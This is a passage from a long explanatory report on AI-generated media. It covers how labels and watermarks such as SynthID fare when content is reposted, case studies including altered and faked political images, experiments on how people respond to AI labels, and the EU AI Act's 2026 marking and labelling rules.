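X's rules already banned synthetic media that could deceive people and lead to harm, with an exception for satire that didn't cause significant confusion. The company would have had to enforce them against Musk, its owner. X also lets volunteers propose corrections called Community Notes, which appear under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. Users proposed notes for Musk's post, but two days later none was showing. Musk later pinned Kohls's original post to his profile and argued that parody is legal. Most people who learned that the voice was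 synthetic probably learned it from news coverage, which many who saw the post will not have seen.

### What happened to the California laws

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, responded to Musk's post by promising to make such manipulation illegal. He signed three laws on 17 September 2024. The first let candidates and others sue people who knowingly distributed deceptive AI material about an election, and required parodies to carry a label. The second required large platforms to remove or label such material around elections. The third requires political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements.

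Kohls challenged the first two in court as soon as Newsom signed them, and X later sued over the platform law. On 2 October, a month before the election, the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", but left in place a requirement for a spoken notice in audio-only material. In August 2025 he ruled that the entire law violated the First Amendment and that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

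The parody label shows why it is hard to legislate for reposting. The notice had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. It would have survived both Musk's repost and a screen recording of it. But Mendez found that on Kohls's video it would have filled the screen and obscured the joke. A small notice in the corner would interfere much less with the speech, but people scrolling past would often miss it.

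### The altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 22 January 2026 the White House's X account posted a picture of the civil rights lawyer and activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying as a federal agent led her away. Levy Armstrong looked composed in a photograph of the same scene that Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had posted less than an hour earlier.

*Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes how The Intercept, an American news site, tried to find out whether Google's AI had made the change. Reporters gave Gemini three files: the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy, and Noem's version. Gemini replied that SynthID indicated AI in the first two and that the third appeared to be the original. The Intercept published this as confirmation.

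A few hours later a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result and asked whether the reporters could. When they tried again, Gemini called the White House picture "an authentic photograph", didn't mention SynthID, and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, though the reporters had asked about the version with tears. In a third check less than an hour later, Gemini did invoke SynthID and answered that Google's AI had not made the image.

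Either the first answer was a false alarm or the third was a miss. The Intercept couldn't tell which, because only Google could test for the mark independently, and Google didn't explain the contradiction. Its spokesperson kept asking for the exact wording of the first question, which the reporters hadn't saved, and ended with "Sorry, don't have anything for you." The second answer isn't evidence about the watermark, because Gemini apparently never ran the detector.

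The fault Schenk documented in July, in which Gemini repeated its answer about the first file for every later one, doesn't obviously explain this. In the first check, Gemini gave different answers about files in the same batch, and the later contradictions were about a single picture. In both episodes, users reached the detector through a chatbot, so an error in the chatbot's reply looked like an error in the watermark.

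Even without SynthID, anyone could check whether the picture was altered by comparing it with Noem's photograph. A lawyer for Levy Armstrong, who was at the arrest, said Levy Armstrong had not cried. The White House didn't dispute that the picture was altered. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), attributes the quoted phrase to Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, who posted it on X. Abigail Jackson, the deputy press secretary, shared a post mocking the criticism.

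Calling the picture a meme treats it as a joke that nobody should have taken literally. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that the label was presumably meant to shield officials from criticism, and that the purpose of this picture was much more ambiguous than that of the administration's earlier cartoons. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, defended the White House's approach. He argued that people who spend their lives online will recognise a meme at once, while their grandparents may not, and will ask about it because it looks real. He also argued that a fierce reaction helps a post spread. By this reasoning, criticism of the picture helps the White House, and a correction does nothing to discourage the next one.

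Neither The Intercept nor Huamani reports how many people saw the picture. The correction was prompt because the original was already public. The Intercept's story also claimed that Google's AI had made the alteration, but The Intercept's later checks didn't support that claim.

### Senator McConnell in hospital

Mitch McConnell, the 84-year-old Republican senator from Kentucky, went into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June 2026 and then largely disappeared from public view. According to Fortune (2026), weeks of speculation followed before he explained on 12 July that a fall had put him in hospital.

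On 7 July the X account @BigPaleTone posted a fake picture of Senator McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. Snopes, a fact-checking site, told readers that the picture was not proof of his condition. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that Snopes detected a SynthID watermark in the picture after people had screenshotted it and shared it across Reddit and X. That fits Google's published tests, but it is only one picture, and the copy Snopes checked may not have been screenshotted many times.

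The Next Web credits Google, but the fake picture of Mitch McConnell on life support seems to have come from OpenAI, which had adopted SynthID only that May. Payne (2026) explains in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* that Lead Stories got its positive result from OpenAI's own verification tool. The Next Web suggests that users could check such images with either Gemini or OpenAI's tool, but only OpenAI's tool should have worked on this one, because Gemini then read only Google's own marks. A careful reader who asked Gemini could have concluded that the picture had no watermark.

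Payne also pointed to tubes that merged into each other, waxy skin and distorted machines, and found no news reports to support the picture. Those clues would have been enough for a fact-checker, but a watermark is much easier to explain to everybody else. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, published on 10 July, points out that a watermark depends on the forger's choice of tool. If the generator had not added one, only the other clues would have been available.

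### The real photograph

On 12 July McConnell's office released a photograph of the senator in a rehabilitation facility, sitting with his wife, Elaine Chao, and holding a newspaper. Many people did not believe it. *Laura Loomer Tears Into Mitch McConnell’s Hospital Photo* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that Loomer, an activist, said the photograph looked AI-generated and called the senator's staff "liars". Others thought it was an old picture from McConnell's hospital stay in 2023. *Mitch McConnell update* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Ron Johnson, a fellow Republican senator, passed on a source's claim that it might be old.

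PolitiFact rated both theories false the next day. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no copy of the photograph online before 12 July. Matthew Stamm, who researches image forensics at Drexel University, analysed its pixels with a doctoral student and found no evidence of AI. Hany Farid's team found none in the faces, lighting or shading, and Google's and OpenAI's tools found none either. The blurred newspaper that doubters had treated as a sign of forgery matched the layout of that day's Washington Post sports page, and Stamm explained that distance, viewing angle and compression normally blur small print.

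The newspaper is the best evidence against the theory of an old photograph. The blank results from the watermark tools add much less. Suppose the tools find a mark in 60% of AI pictures and never raise a false alarm. A blank result should then lower a 50% suspicion that the photograph is AI-made to 29%, and a 90% suspicion to 78%. A person who suspects the senator's office of deliberate forgery will assume that the staff picked a tool without a watermark, in which case the blank result is almost no evidence. The forensic analyses are better evidence because they don't require the forger's cooperation, but they too rest on not finding something.

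Some of the supposed evidence against the photograph was itself made with AI. A sharp close-up of the newspaper, full of garbled letters, circulated as proof that AI had generated the page. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, explains that AI hallucinated the garbled letters, and that enlarging the real photograph only produces larger blurry text. If the tool that made the close-up had added a watermark, a detector would correctly identify the close-up as AI-made, and someone could cite that result against the original. Microsoft's researchers had warned of an attack like this, but the same thing can happen when someone simply tries to sharpen a picture with an AI tool.

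X's chatbot, Grok, made matters worse by telling users that the photograph was "the exact same one" from April 2023. Chatbots make such mistakes fairly often. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that it had found 39 major errors in the first five months of its chatbot trial. Most of the models it asked wrongly identified an AI picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real.

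The doubts continued for at least two more weeks. Over the weekend of 18 July, people attributed another hospital picture, with possible AI glitches, to McConnell's staff. *NO EVIDENCE Mitch McConnell's Staff Posted Hospital Photo Containing Possible AI Glitches* (Payne, 2026) quotes a representative of the senator's office: "If it's not on our website, then no, I cannot confirm". Checking the office's website is a crude test of provenance, but quite a good one for rejecting fakes. It was less good for supporting the real photograph, because the website had cropped it to fit the page, and some users took the cropped version for the 2023 "original". When the office released a second photograph on 27 July, a podcast host questioned that one too, according to Raw Story's *Odd detail in new McConnell photo flagged by family friend* (2026).

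The fake of 7 July may have contributed to the disbelief that met the real photograph five days later. But weeks of silence from the senator's office had already given people a reason to suspect a cover-up, and some of the doubters had political reasons to promote that suspicion.

McConnell's office lacked a positive signal. A valid camera manifest with an independent timestamp would have answered the claim that the picture dated from 2023. Stamm told McCullough that there is no ironclad way to date a photograph once it has circulated online. The office could have published the original file for anyone to check. A sceptic could still have said that the camera had been pointed at a screen, so pictures from other people would have helped more. Stamm recommended looking for such pictures, but McConnell's office was the only source.

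Detectors can also cast doubt on real pictures. In October 2026 Full Fact found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. A politician's denial doesn't prove much, and someone may have used an AI editing feature without thinking of it as AI. Still, the update suggests that the detector was at least partly at fault. A false result about a politician's image is more damaging than one in a test set, because opponents can quote it.

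### Labelled clips reposted as real

Smaller accounts strip labels as Musk did. On 17 April 2026 a TikTok account that specialises in invented clips of celebrities and politicians posted a video of Kai Trump, the president's granddaughter, vowing never to accept her father's fiancée as her mother. The words "AI-generated" appeared in the corner, and TikTok displayed a tag showing that the creator had labelled it. Five days later an X user posted the video as real. Payne's *FAKE Video Shows Kai Trump Saying, 'I Will Never Accept Bettina Anderson* points out that the TikTok tag had gone but the words in the corner were still legible. The X user either missed or ignored them.

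The October 2026 clip of Susan Dell, the philanthropist married to the founder of Dell Technologies, went through more accounts. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026) traced it to an Instagram account that posts AI-made content, which published it on 16 October with an AI disclaimer and a caption naming the tools, CapCut and Seedance 2.5. A week later, a second Instagram account reposted it with a Portuguese caption that also disclosed AI and said the video illustrated a conspiracy theory that Dell has reptilian ancestry. On 28 October, an X account posted it with the words "OMG, this isn't AI. something broke her!!!"

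Both disclosures were in captions, which didn't carry over to X. The account names overlaid on the video did, and Lead Stories traced them to the two Instagram posts. The creators presumably added their names to get credit, but the names became the clip's most useful provenance signal. Forensic detectors agreed that the clip was AI-made, though one rated the opening only 4% likely to be AI before its score rose to 99%. That detector could have cleared a version cut to the first few moments.

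### Why a famous poster changes the problem

When a head of department or the platform's owner posts an AI image or video, the account's standing makes the post more credible, and viewers have less reason to look for a label than if an unknown creator had posted it. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that altered images from credible sources fix an idea of what is happening instead of showing what is actually happening. Government accounts are a special case because journalists and courts routinely treat them as primary sources.

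A famous post also collects most of its views before a correction can arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that a post's views fall off so that half of those still to come arrive in the next six hours. A notice that appears under the post can then reach only this share of its views:

| Delay before the notice appears | Share of views still to come |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 6 hours | 50% |
| 12 hours | 25% |
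| 24 hours | 6% |
| 48 hours | 0.4% |

The percentages would be the same for an obscure account, but if a notice takes 24 hours to appear on a post that reaches 100 million views, about 94 million of those views come before it. Uploaded copies add to that number. If someone uses the platform's repost button, their followers see the same post, so a notice added later appears there too. If they save the video and upload it, the copy is a new post with no notice, and its view count starts at zero.

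Finally, the poster may know that the content is false and post it anyway. In July 2026 President Trump posted an AI video of himself as a doctor treating celebrities for "Trump Derangement Syndrome", with invented testimonials from Robert De Niro and Julia Roberts, according to OECD's *Trump Shares AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targeting Celebrities*. Few viewers will have mistaken it for news footage. A realistic fake of Trump using a walker, posted by the Democratic strategist Keith Edwards, had about 6 million views before the end of the week. Particle's *Viral Trump Walker Photo Proven Fake by Google SynthID Watermark* reports that a SynthID watermark again showed the image was fake.

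In 2025, Newsom's office posted a photograph of Trump edited to make his face puffier and more wrinkled. MEAWW's *Is viral image of Donald Trump looking puffy and 'seriously ill' real* quotes the office's reply to Snopes: "Of course it's edited — that's why it's so funny." Musk had used much the same defence for the Harris video, which Newsom had promised to outlaw. Versions of the Trump picture had circulated since 2022, so it may well have been made without AI, in which case no AI label would apply.

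### What platforms can do at the moment of reposting

The easiest improvement is for platforms to show the creator's disclosure on copies of a video. When Musk shared Kohls's video, X already had the original post and its title, so its software could have displayed the word "parody" under the copy. A platform's own AI label should also stay on the video when other people repost it. This would not need a detector or a judgement about whether the video was deceptive. It would only work within one platform, though, and the Dell and Kai Trump clips crossed from one to another.

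For items that arrive from outside, a platform has to look for a signal in the file. The possibilities differ a good deal between the cases:

| Item posted on X | What X could have looked for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake McConnell picture | SynthID, with OpenAI's detector | A reliable AI label |
| Levy Armstrong picture | A near-match with Noem's photograph | A link to the original for comparison |
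| Kai Trump clip | The words "AI-generated" in the frame | An AI label, if software reads the text |
| Susan Dell clip | A fingerprint of the labelled Instagram post | An AI label, if Meta shared its records |
| Real McConnell photograph | Nothing available | No label, and no help for the office |

The fingerprint of the Levy Armstrong picture would not have shown that the tears were false, but it could have matched the altered picture to Noem's photograph. Journalists exposed the alteration by comparing the two. For the first row, platforms would need agreements with the AI companies.

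Checking every upload this way is expensive, so a platform could sensibly prioritize by reach and run its full set of checks whenever a post passes 100,000 views. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected had a median of 160,000 views, so more than half of them would have been checked. Posts from famous accounts pass the threshold early. When Musk's post reached 100,000 views, more than 99.9% of its eventual 123 million were still to come. Automatic checks take seconds, so most viewers would have seen the result. Human review is slower. If the views built up over three days, the post would have gained an average of 1.7 million views for every hour of review, and more at the start.

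A platform could also warn users before they post an item that carries an AI mark. This should help with careless users, who may be the majority. It would not have prevented the White House picture, and it probably would not have prevented Musk's post.

Platforms should be more careful with forensic detectors. Rawad Baroud, chief executive of the detection company ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, that resizing and compression can cause these tools to flag real images as AI-generated. Blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can do the same, and Baroud noted that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. Since platforms resize and compress uploads, a platform that used such a detector to label images automatically would tend to mislabel genuine war photographs after people had copied them a few times. The labels would give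 anyone who wanted to dismiss the photographs an official-looking reason to do so.

The sounder policy is to label a post automatically only when it has a readable watermark, a valid manifest or a visible notice, and to send posts flagged only by forensic analysis to human reviewers. This would miss unmarked fakes, perhaps including the picture of Levy Armstrong, which nobody has shown to carry a watermark. Exposing those would still require someone with the original photograph and a platform willing to put a correction under a post from the White House.

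## Experiments on what people believe after they have seen an AI label

Even if a platform kept an AI label on every copy of a video, the label would disappear when a viewer described the video to a friend. The description would depend on what the viewer believed about the video. Several experiments have measured what people believe after seeing a label, but they asked for judgements within minutes and didn't follow any claim through a retelling.

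### A confession that viewers know is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing and asked whether that person was guilty. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer admitted that someone had seen her eating meat. Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", some read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others got no warning. In the first two experiments, a control group saw a version in which background noise covered the incriminating words.

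Participants rated guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer if the only evidence is a fake. They also explained their answers. These are the shares who leaned towards guilty and cited the video:

| Experiment | Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (official) | Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
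| 2 (official) | Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| 3 (influencer) | Deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| 3 (influencer) | Real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In the second experiment's control group, the share was 10.4% and the average guilt rating was −0.29. The average rating was 2.14 among participants who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who saw it with the specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect.

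Across the three experiments, 129 people saw a warning, watched the deepfake and said they thought it was fake. Of these, 64 still relied on what the video showed to conclude that the person was guilty, so disbelief in the warning doesn't explain why the video influenced them.

The groups were small. The 47.1% comes from 34 people, so the true figure could be from about 30% to 65%. The "guilty" count also includes people who answered "maybe yes", which was roughly the average answer in the warned groups.

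A harder problem is that Carter is a fictional character. Some participants may have treated the deepfake like a film, in which a character can be guilty even though the scenes are staged. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although no participant suggested it in their written explanation.

The general warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, but it didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered ratings for the real video, from 2.18 to 1.49. The researchers therefore advise against general warnings, which seem to make people doubt everything a little. Wrongly flagging the real video as a deepfake reduced its credibility even more, which is a reason to be careful with unreliable detectors.

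In a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,250 people in Britain for each of two experiments. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. This time the warning added that the content was "likely to be false", so participants had less reason to think that the accusation in a fake video might still be true. Warned viewers still rated the politician's guilt higher than people who had only read about the accident.

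In the second experiment, a voiceover also introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. With both the warning and the bad reputation, the video still had about half the effect it had with the doctor introduction and no warning.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that a retraction leaves a gap in the story. People know that a driver fled, and if they reject the accusation, they have no other suspect. If that is right, a correction should work better when it supplies the true account, as the original photograph did for the White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

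*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Communication Research* that used invented political candidates. Deepfakes reduced support for the candidates even when viewers suspected the footage was fake, and fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage.

### Labels on persuasive arguments

A label seems to matter much less when the content is an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author.

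The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. In the AI group, 94.6% of participants believed the label, but their support differed by only 0.11 points from that of the group with no label. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −1.73 to +1.96, so even at the lower end the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older participants, however, moved about 3 points less when told that an AI rather than a human expert had written the message.

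This is less worrying than the deepfake result. Someone who reads an argument for paying student-athletes can judge the reasons regardless of who wrote them, whereas a filmed confession is evidence only if the person really confessed. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen issues on which few people have firm views. The experiment shows that a label does little to make an accurate argument on an unfamiliar subject less persuasive, but it didn't test labels on invented news stories.

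There is some evidence that AI labels lower the credibility of news. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a probability sample of British adults received an article, labelled as AI-generated for half of them. The label made the article seem less accurate but had little other effect.

### Wording, belief and sharing

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of label wording, with two experiments on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. The post had no label, a process label describing how the image was made, a harm label warning that it could mislead people, or a combination of the two.

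Every label modestly reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label combining AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead lowered it by 0.34. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.14 puts the average person who saw the label at about the 44th percentile of those who didn't, and a reduction of 0.34 at about the 37th.

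The plain AI label lowered people's stated willingness to share by only 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations in the two experiments, and neither change was statistically significant. The three labels that didn't mention AI did reduce willingness to share in the first experiment. Someone who only half believes a labelled picture may still pass it on, and the next person may receive a copy without the label.

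The participants reported their intentions about a single post, and some said they hadn't noticed the label, a small banner under the picture. Labels may be even easier to miss in a busy feed. People's familiarity with AI images has also changed a lot since 2023.

Other research suggests that labels can reduce engagement, at least with promotional content. *AI labels reduce social media engagement* (Sørensen) describes experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which people engaged less with posts labelled as AI-generated or AI-enhanced than with human-made ones, especially when the posts appealed to emotion. Lower engagement could be useful if the post is fake, but Rijsbosch and colleagues note that it could also discourage creators from disclosing AI use.

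### Why unlabelled posts can gain credibility

If a platform labels some posts, users may conclude that it has checked the rest. Researchers first described this implied-truth effect for fact-checking labels. When some false stories carried a warning, people believed the unmarked ones more. With AI labels, the equivalent mistake is to assume that an unlabelled picture is a genuine photograph, or that the claim attached to it is true.

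*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI labels affect what people believe. Its 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the European Union, each judged 24 posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw a label on every AI-generated image. In the last group, a third of the posts either had a label on a human-made image or lacked one on an AI-generated image.

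The odds ratios in the paper imply roughly these differences between the control group and the two groups that saw labels:

| Post | Usually labelled? | Change in correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Yes | Up about 3 percentage points |
| True claim, AI image | Yes | Down about 5 points |
| False claim, human-made image | No | Down about 3 points |
| True claim, human-made image | No | No clear change |

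Participants seem to have treated the label as evidence of whether the claim was true. With labels, they rejected more false claims that came with AI images, but they also rejected more true ones, and they believed more false claims that came with ordinary photographs. Overall, labels made them slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

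The implied-truth effect therefore appears with AI labels in this experiment, but the overall evidence is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that an earlier study of AI labels on news headlines, by Altay and Gilardi, found no such effect. Other experiments have found the opposite problem, in which warnings make people distrust true and false material alike. Spearing and colleagues saw a hint of this, since warned participants also trusted the accompanying voiceover less. The instructions may matter too, because Höltervennhoff's participants knew that they were looking for false claims and that the platform had a labelling system, while many real users have never noticed such a system.

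Copying makes the mistake worse. If 30% of the pictures in a feed are AI-made, a user who assumes the platform labels 90% of them will think an unlabelled picture has only about a 4% chance of being AI-made. If the platform labels only 33% of them, the rate Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes, the chance is about 22%. Every screenshot or repost that loses its label widens this gap, and the user cannot see this happening.

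A rough calculation shows when labelling could do more harm than good. Suppose a label lowers belief in a false post by *a* points, while the presence of labels elsewhere raises belief in unlabelled false posts by *b* points. Labelling reduces total belief in false posts only if the share that carries a label is greater than

*b / (a + b)*

With *a* and *b* both about 3, as in this experiment, platforms would have to label more than half of the false posts people see to lower average belief in them. If they labelled 33%, average belief in false posts would rise by about one point. This is only an illustration, because the 3-point rise was for human-made images and might be different for AI images that had lost their labels.

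Clark and Lewandowsky tested a more forceful label, a specific warning that participants read before the video. It reduced the share who relied on the deepfake by 30 to 40 points. If *a* were 30 and *b* stayed at 3, labelling would do more good than harm once platforms labelled 9% of false posts. But a forceful label might also raise *b*, because people would be more likely to notice when it was missing.

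### Fake soldiers and the people who comforted them

*Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact article from April, identified at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI videos of American service members during the Iran war. Many of the soldiers wept or spoke to their parents, and some asked viewers to follow the account. The videos had 29.6 million views in total. Some were labelled as AI-generated, but commenters on those didn't seem to realise that the soldiers were fake. The accounts disappeared after PolitiFact contacted the platforms.

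The comments show that some people are taken in despite the label. They can't show how many, because most viewers don't comment, and those who recognise a fake have less reason to send it good wishes. If one view in a thousand led to a comment, there would be about 30,000 comments. Even if every commenter believed the video, there would be no evidence about the other 99.9% of views. Account owners can also delete sceptical replies or post encouraging ones themselves.

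It's also unclear whether people who leave kind comments believe the video. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of posts about Sudan, sorted comments into four groups: trusting, distrusting, indifferent to whether the footage was real, and "irrelevant", for comments that revealed little about belief. A heart emoji under a soldier's video would probably belong in the last group. Commenters who clearly believed the video may also not have seen the label.

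A platform could learn much more by showing the label to a random half of viewers and comparing how many in each half followed the account, shared the video or reported it. Google tested its text watermark on Gemini users in much the same way.

### What labels do well

The experiments support using labels to tell people how something was made, a narrower purpose than fighting misinformation. In Wittenberg's second experiment, people rated the AI label 0.65 standard deviations more helpful for this than a label that only warned of misleading content. Of the participants in Höltervennhoff's study who had seen labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% didn't. People choosing music or deciding whether to trust a product photo may care about AI use even if nothing is false.

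AI labels can work better when they give more detail or explain why AI was used. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 people, more detailed labels seemed more transparent to participants and didn't change their engagement. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which people responded better to AI news images when the publisher explained that it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it gave a simple disclaimer. Giving a reason would suit a newsroom that illustrates a true story with an AI image, since a bare label tends to make the story less believable.

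For misleading content, the label that combined AI origin with a warning reduced belief most, so there is a good case for using it on deepfakes of real people. But a watermark or manifest can support only the claim of AI origin. Somebody has to judge that the post is misleading, and a wrong judgement will make people doubt genuine footage. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that platforms consider removing deepfakes, since an accusation in a deepfake still has some influence on people who believe the warning. Removal would be justified for a fabricated confession by a real person, but removing a genuine video by mistake would do more harm than wrongly labelling it.

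Once a fact-checker has made the judgement, a platform could store it with the video's fingerprint and show the full warning on every matching copy, including those that arrive without a label. The warning would still not reach people who only hear the video retold in conversation.

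## The European labelling rules of 2026 and what they reach

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required companies that offer generative AI in the European Union to put machine-readable marks on what their systems produce. It also requires some people who use AI professionally to add a label that others can see or hear. Nearly all of these duties fall on whoever generates or first publishes the content, rather than on the people and platforms that copy it afterwards.

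### Who must mark and who must label

Article 50 distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, as Google does with Gemini. A deployer uses a system for professional purposes, for example to make an advertisement or illustrate a news story.

Providers must mark synthetic images, video, sound and text in a form that software can read, and must make the mark detectable. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark without an available detector does not comply. The duty covers companies outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. It doesn't cover source code, very short outputs such as captions, or minor changes such as correcting grammar or removing noise from a recording.

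Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the law defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission's reading also covers subjects that could plausibly exist, so the TikTok videos of invented soldiers weeping would qualify. Deployers must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it. People must be able to understand the label without a tool, so a deployer can't rely on the generator's watermark.

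These duties began on 2 August 2026. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output. Nobody has to mark older material retroactively, so the duties don't cover the Harris parody, the first "I Run" or the fake picture of Senator McConnell. These examples are still useful for working out what the rules would require of similar content today.

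A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, its AI Office handles systems built on their maker's own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

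Enforcement has barely started. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, calls a Polish office that opened on 28 October the EU's first fully established national AI enforcement body. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but doesn't specify a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) fills in the details. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the final text appeared on 10 June. The Commission and a board of national representatives approved it on 8 and 9 July as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

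Signing is voluntary. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but must show by other means that their methods are good enough, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will assess those methods individually.

The Code's central rule requires at least two layers of marking on images, sound, video, and text inside a file such as a PDF. One layer is digitally signed metadata with a timestamp, for which Content Credentials are the obvious choice, and the other is an invisible watermark. Text on a web page or in a chat needs only a watermark because the drafters assume it can't carry metadata, although C2PA now allows a manifest in plain text.

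Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark. The drafters consider 200 tokens the shortest length at which current methods have basic reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall. The script of the New Hampshire robocall, at about 100 words, would be exempt as text, but a synthetic recording of it would still need a mark.

Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and neither is enough by itself. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, notes that an earlier draft required them "where necessary". The drafters also dropped a separate requirement for a watermark that anyone could read.

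Signatories must make sure that detection still works after ordinary alterations. The Code's list includes compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. It also includes printing and scanning a picture, filming a screen, and playing a recording aloud and recording it again, all examples of what engineers call the "analogue hole". The list covers every kind of copying discussed so far except re-performance.

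The Code sets no passing score for the items on this list. Companies must meet the requirement as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they test against their own benchmarks. They also assess their marks in combination, so a company need not preserve metadata in a screenshot if its watermark can still be read.

Under the Commission's guidelines, feasibility doesn't depend on a particular company's resources, but no company has to adopt experimental methods. A regulator could argue that it is feasible for a watermark to survive being captured by a camera, because StegaStamp, published in 2020, does so. Google could reply that StegaStamp leaves visible flaws and that the law takes cost and established practice into account. A company would have a stronger case for sound played across a room, since all nine watermarks that Wen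 and colleagues tested failed at five metres.

Each signatory must offer a free detector for its marks, and must open it to the public if the public might see the content. It can limit text detectors to verified experts, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must get free access with no limit on volume. Google prohibits bulk checks on its public website, so these groups would need another way to run them. Platforms would have to check far more files than anyone else, but they are not guaranteed unlimited access.

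The detector must report which kind of mark it found. Users can also ask for a digitally signed result that includes a hash of the file and the time of the check. Such a record would have helped The Intercept's reporters when Gemini gave contradictory answers about the White House picture.

By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can connect them through a common interface, run a shared detector, add a "signpost" (a publicly readable mark that identifies which detector to use), or choose another method that works comparably well. This would help in cases like the McConnell fake, whose watermark only OpenAI's tool could read, though a signpost, like the watermark, has to survive the copying.

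**Visible labels.** Deployers who sign must use an icon or label built around the capital letters "AI". The EU offers three free icons: one for fully generated content, one for modified content and a plain one. Tests in several countries found that people noticed and understood the icons better when the icons included a word such as "modified". Bontcheva and colleagues present the label as information about how content was made, not about whether it is trustworthy. Experiments on labels support this narrower purpose.

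The label should be part of the picture or video, unless the deployer uses an equivalent, such as an overlay displayed on top of it. In a video, the label must appear at the beginning and after interruptions, and at regular intervals where possible, partly because people share screenshots and short clips. A sound recording needs a spoken notice at the start, with reminders where appropriate.

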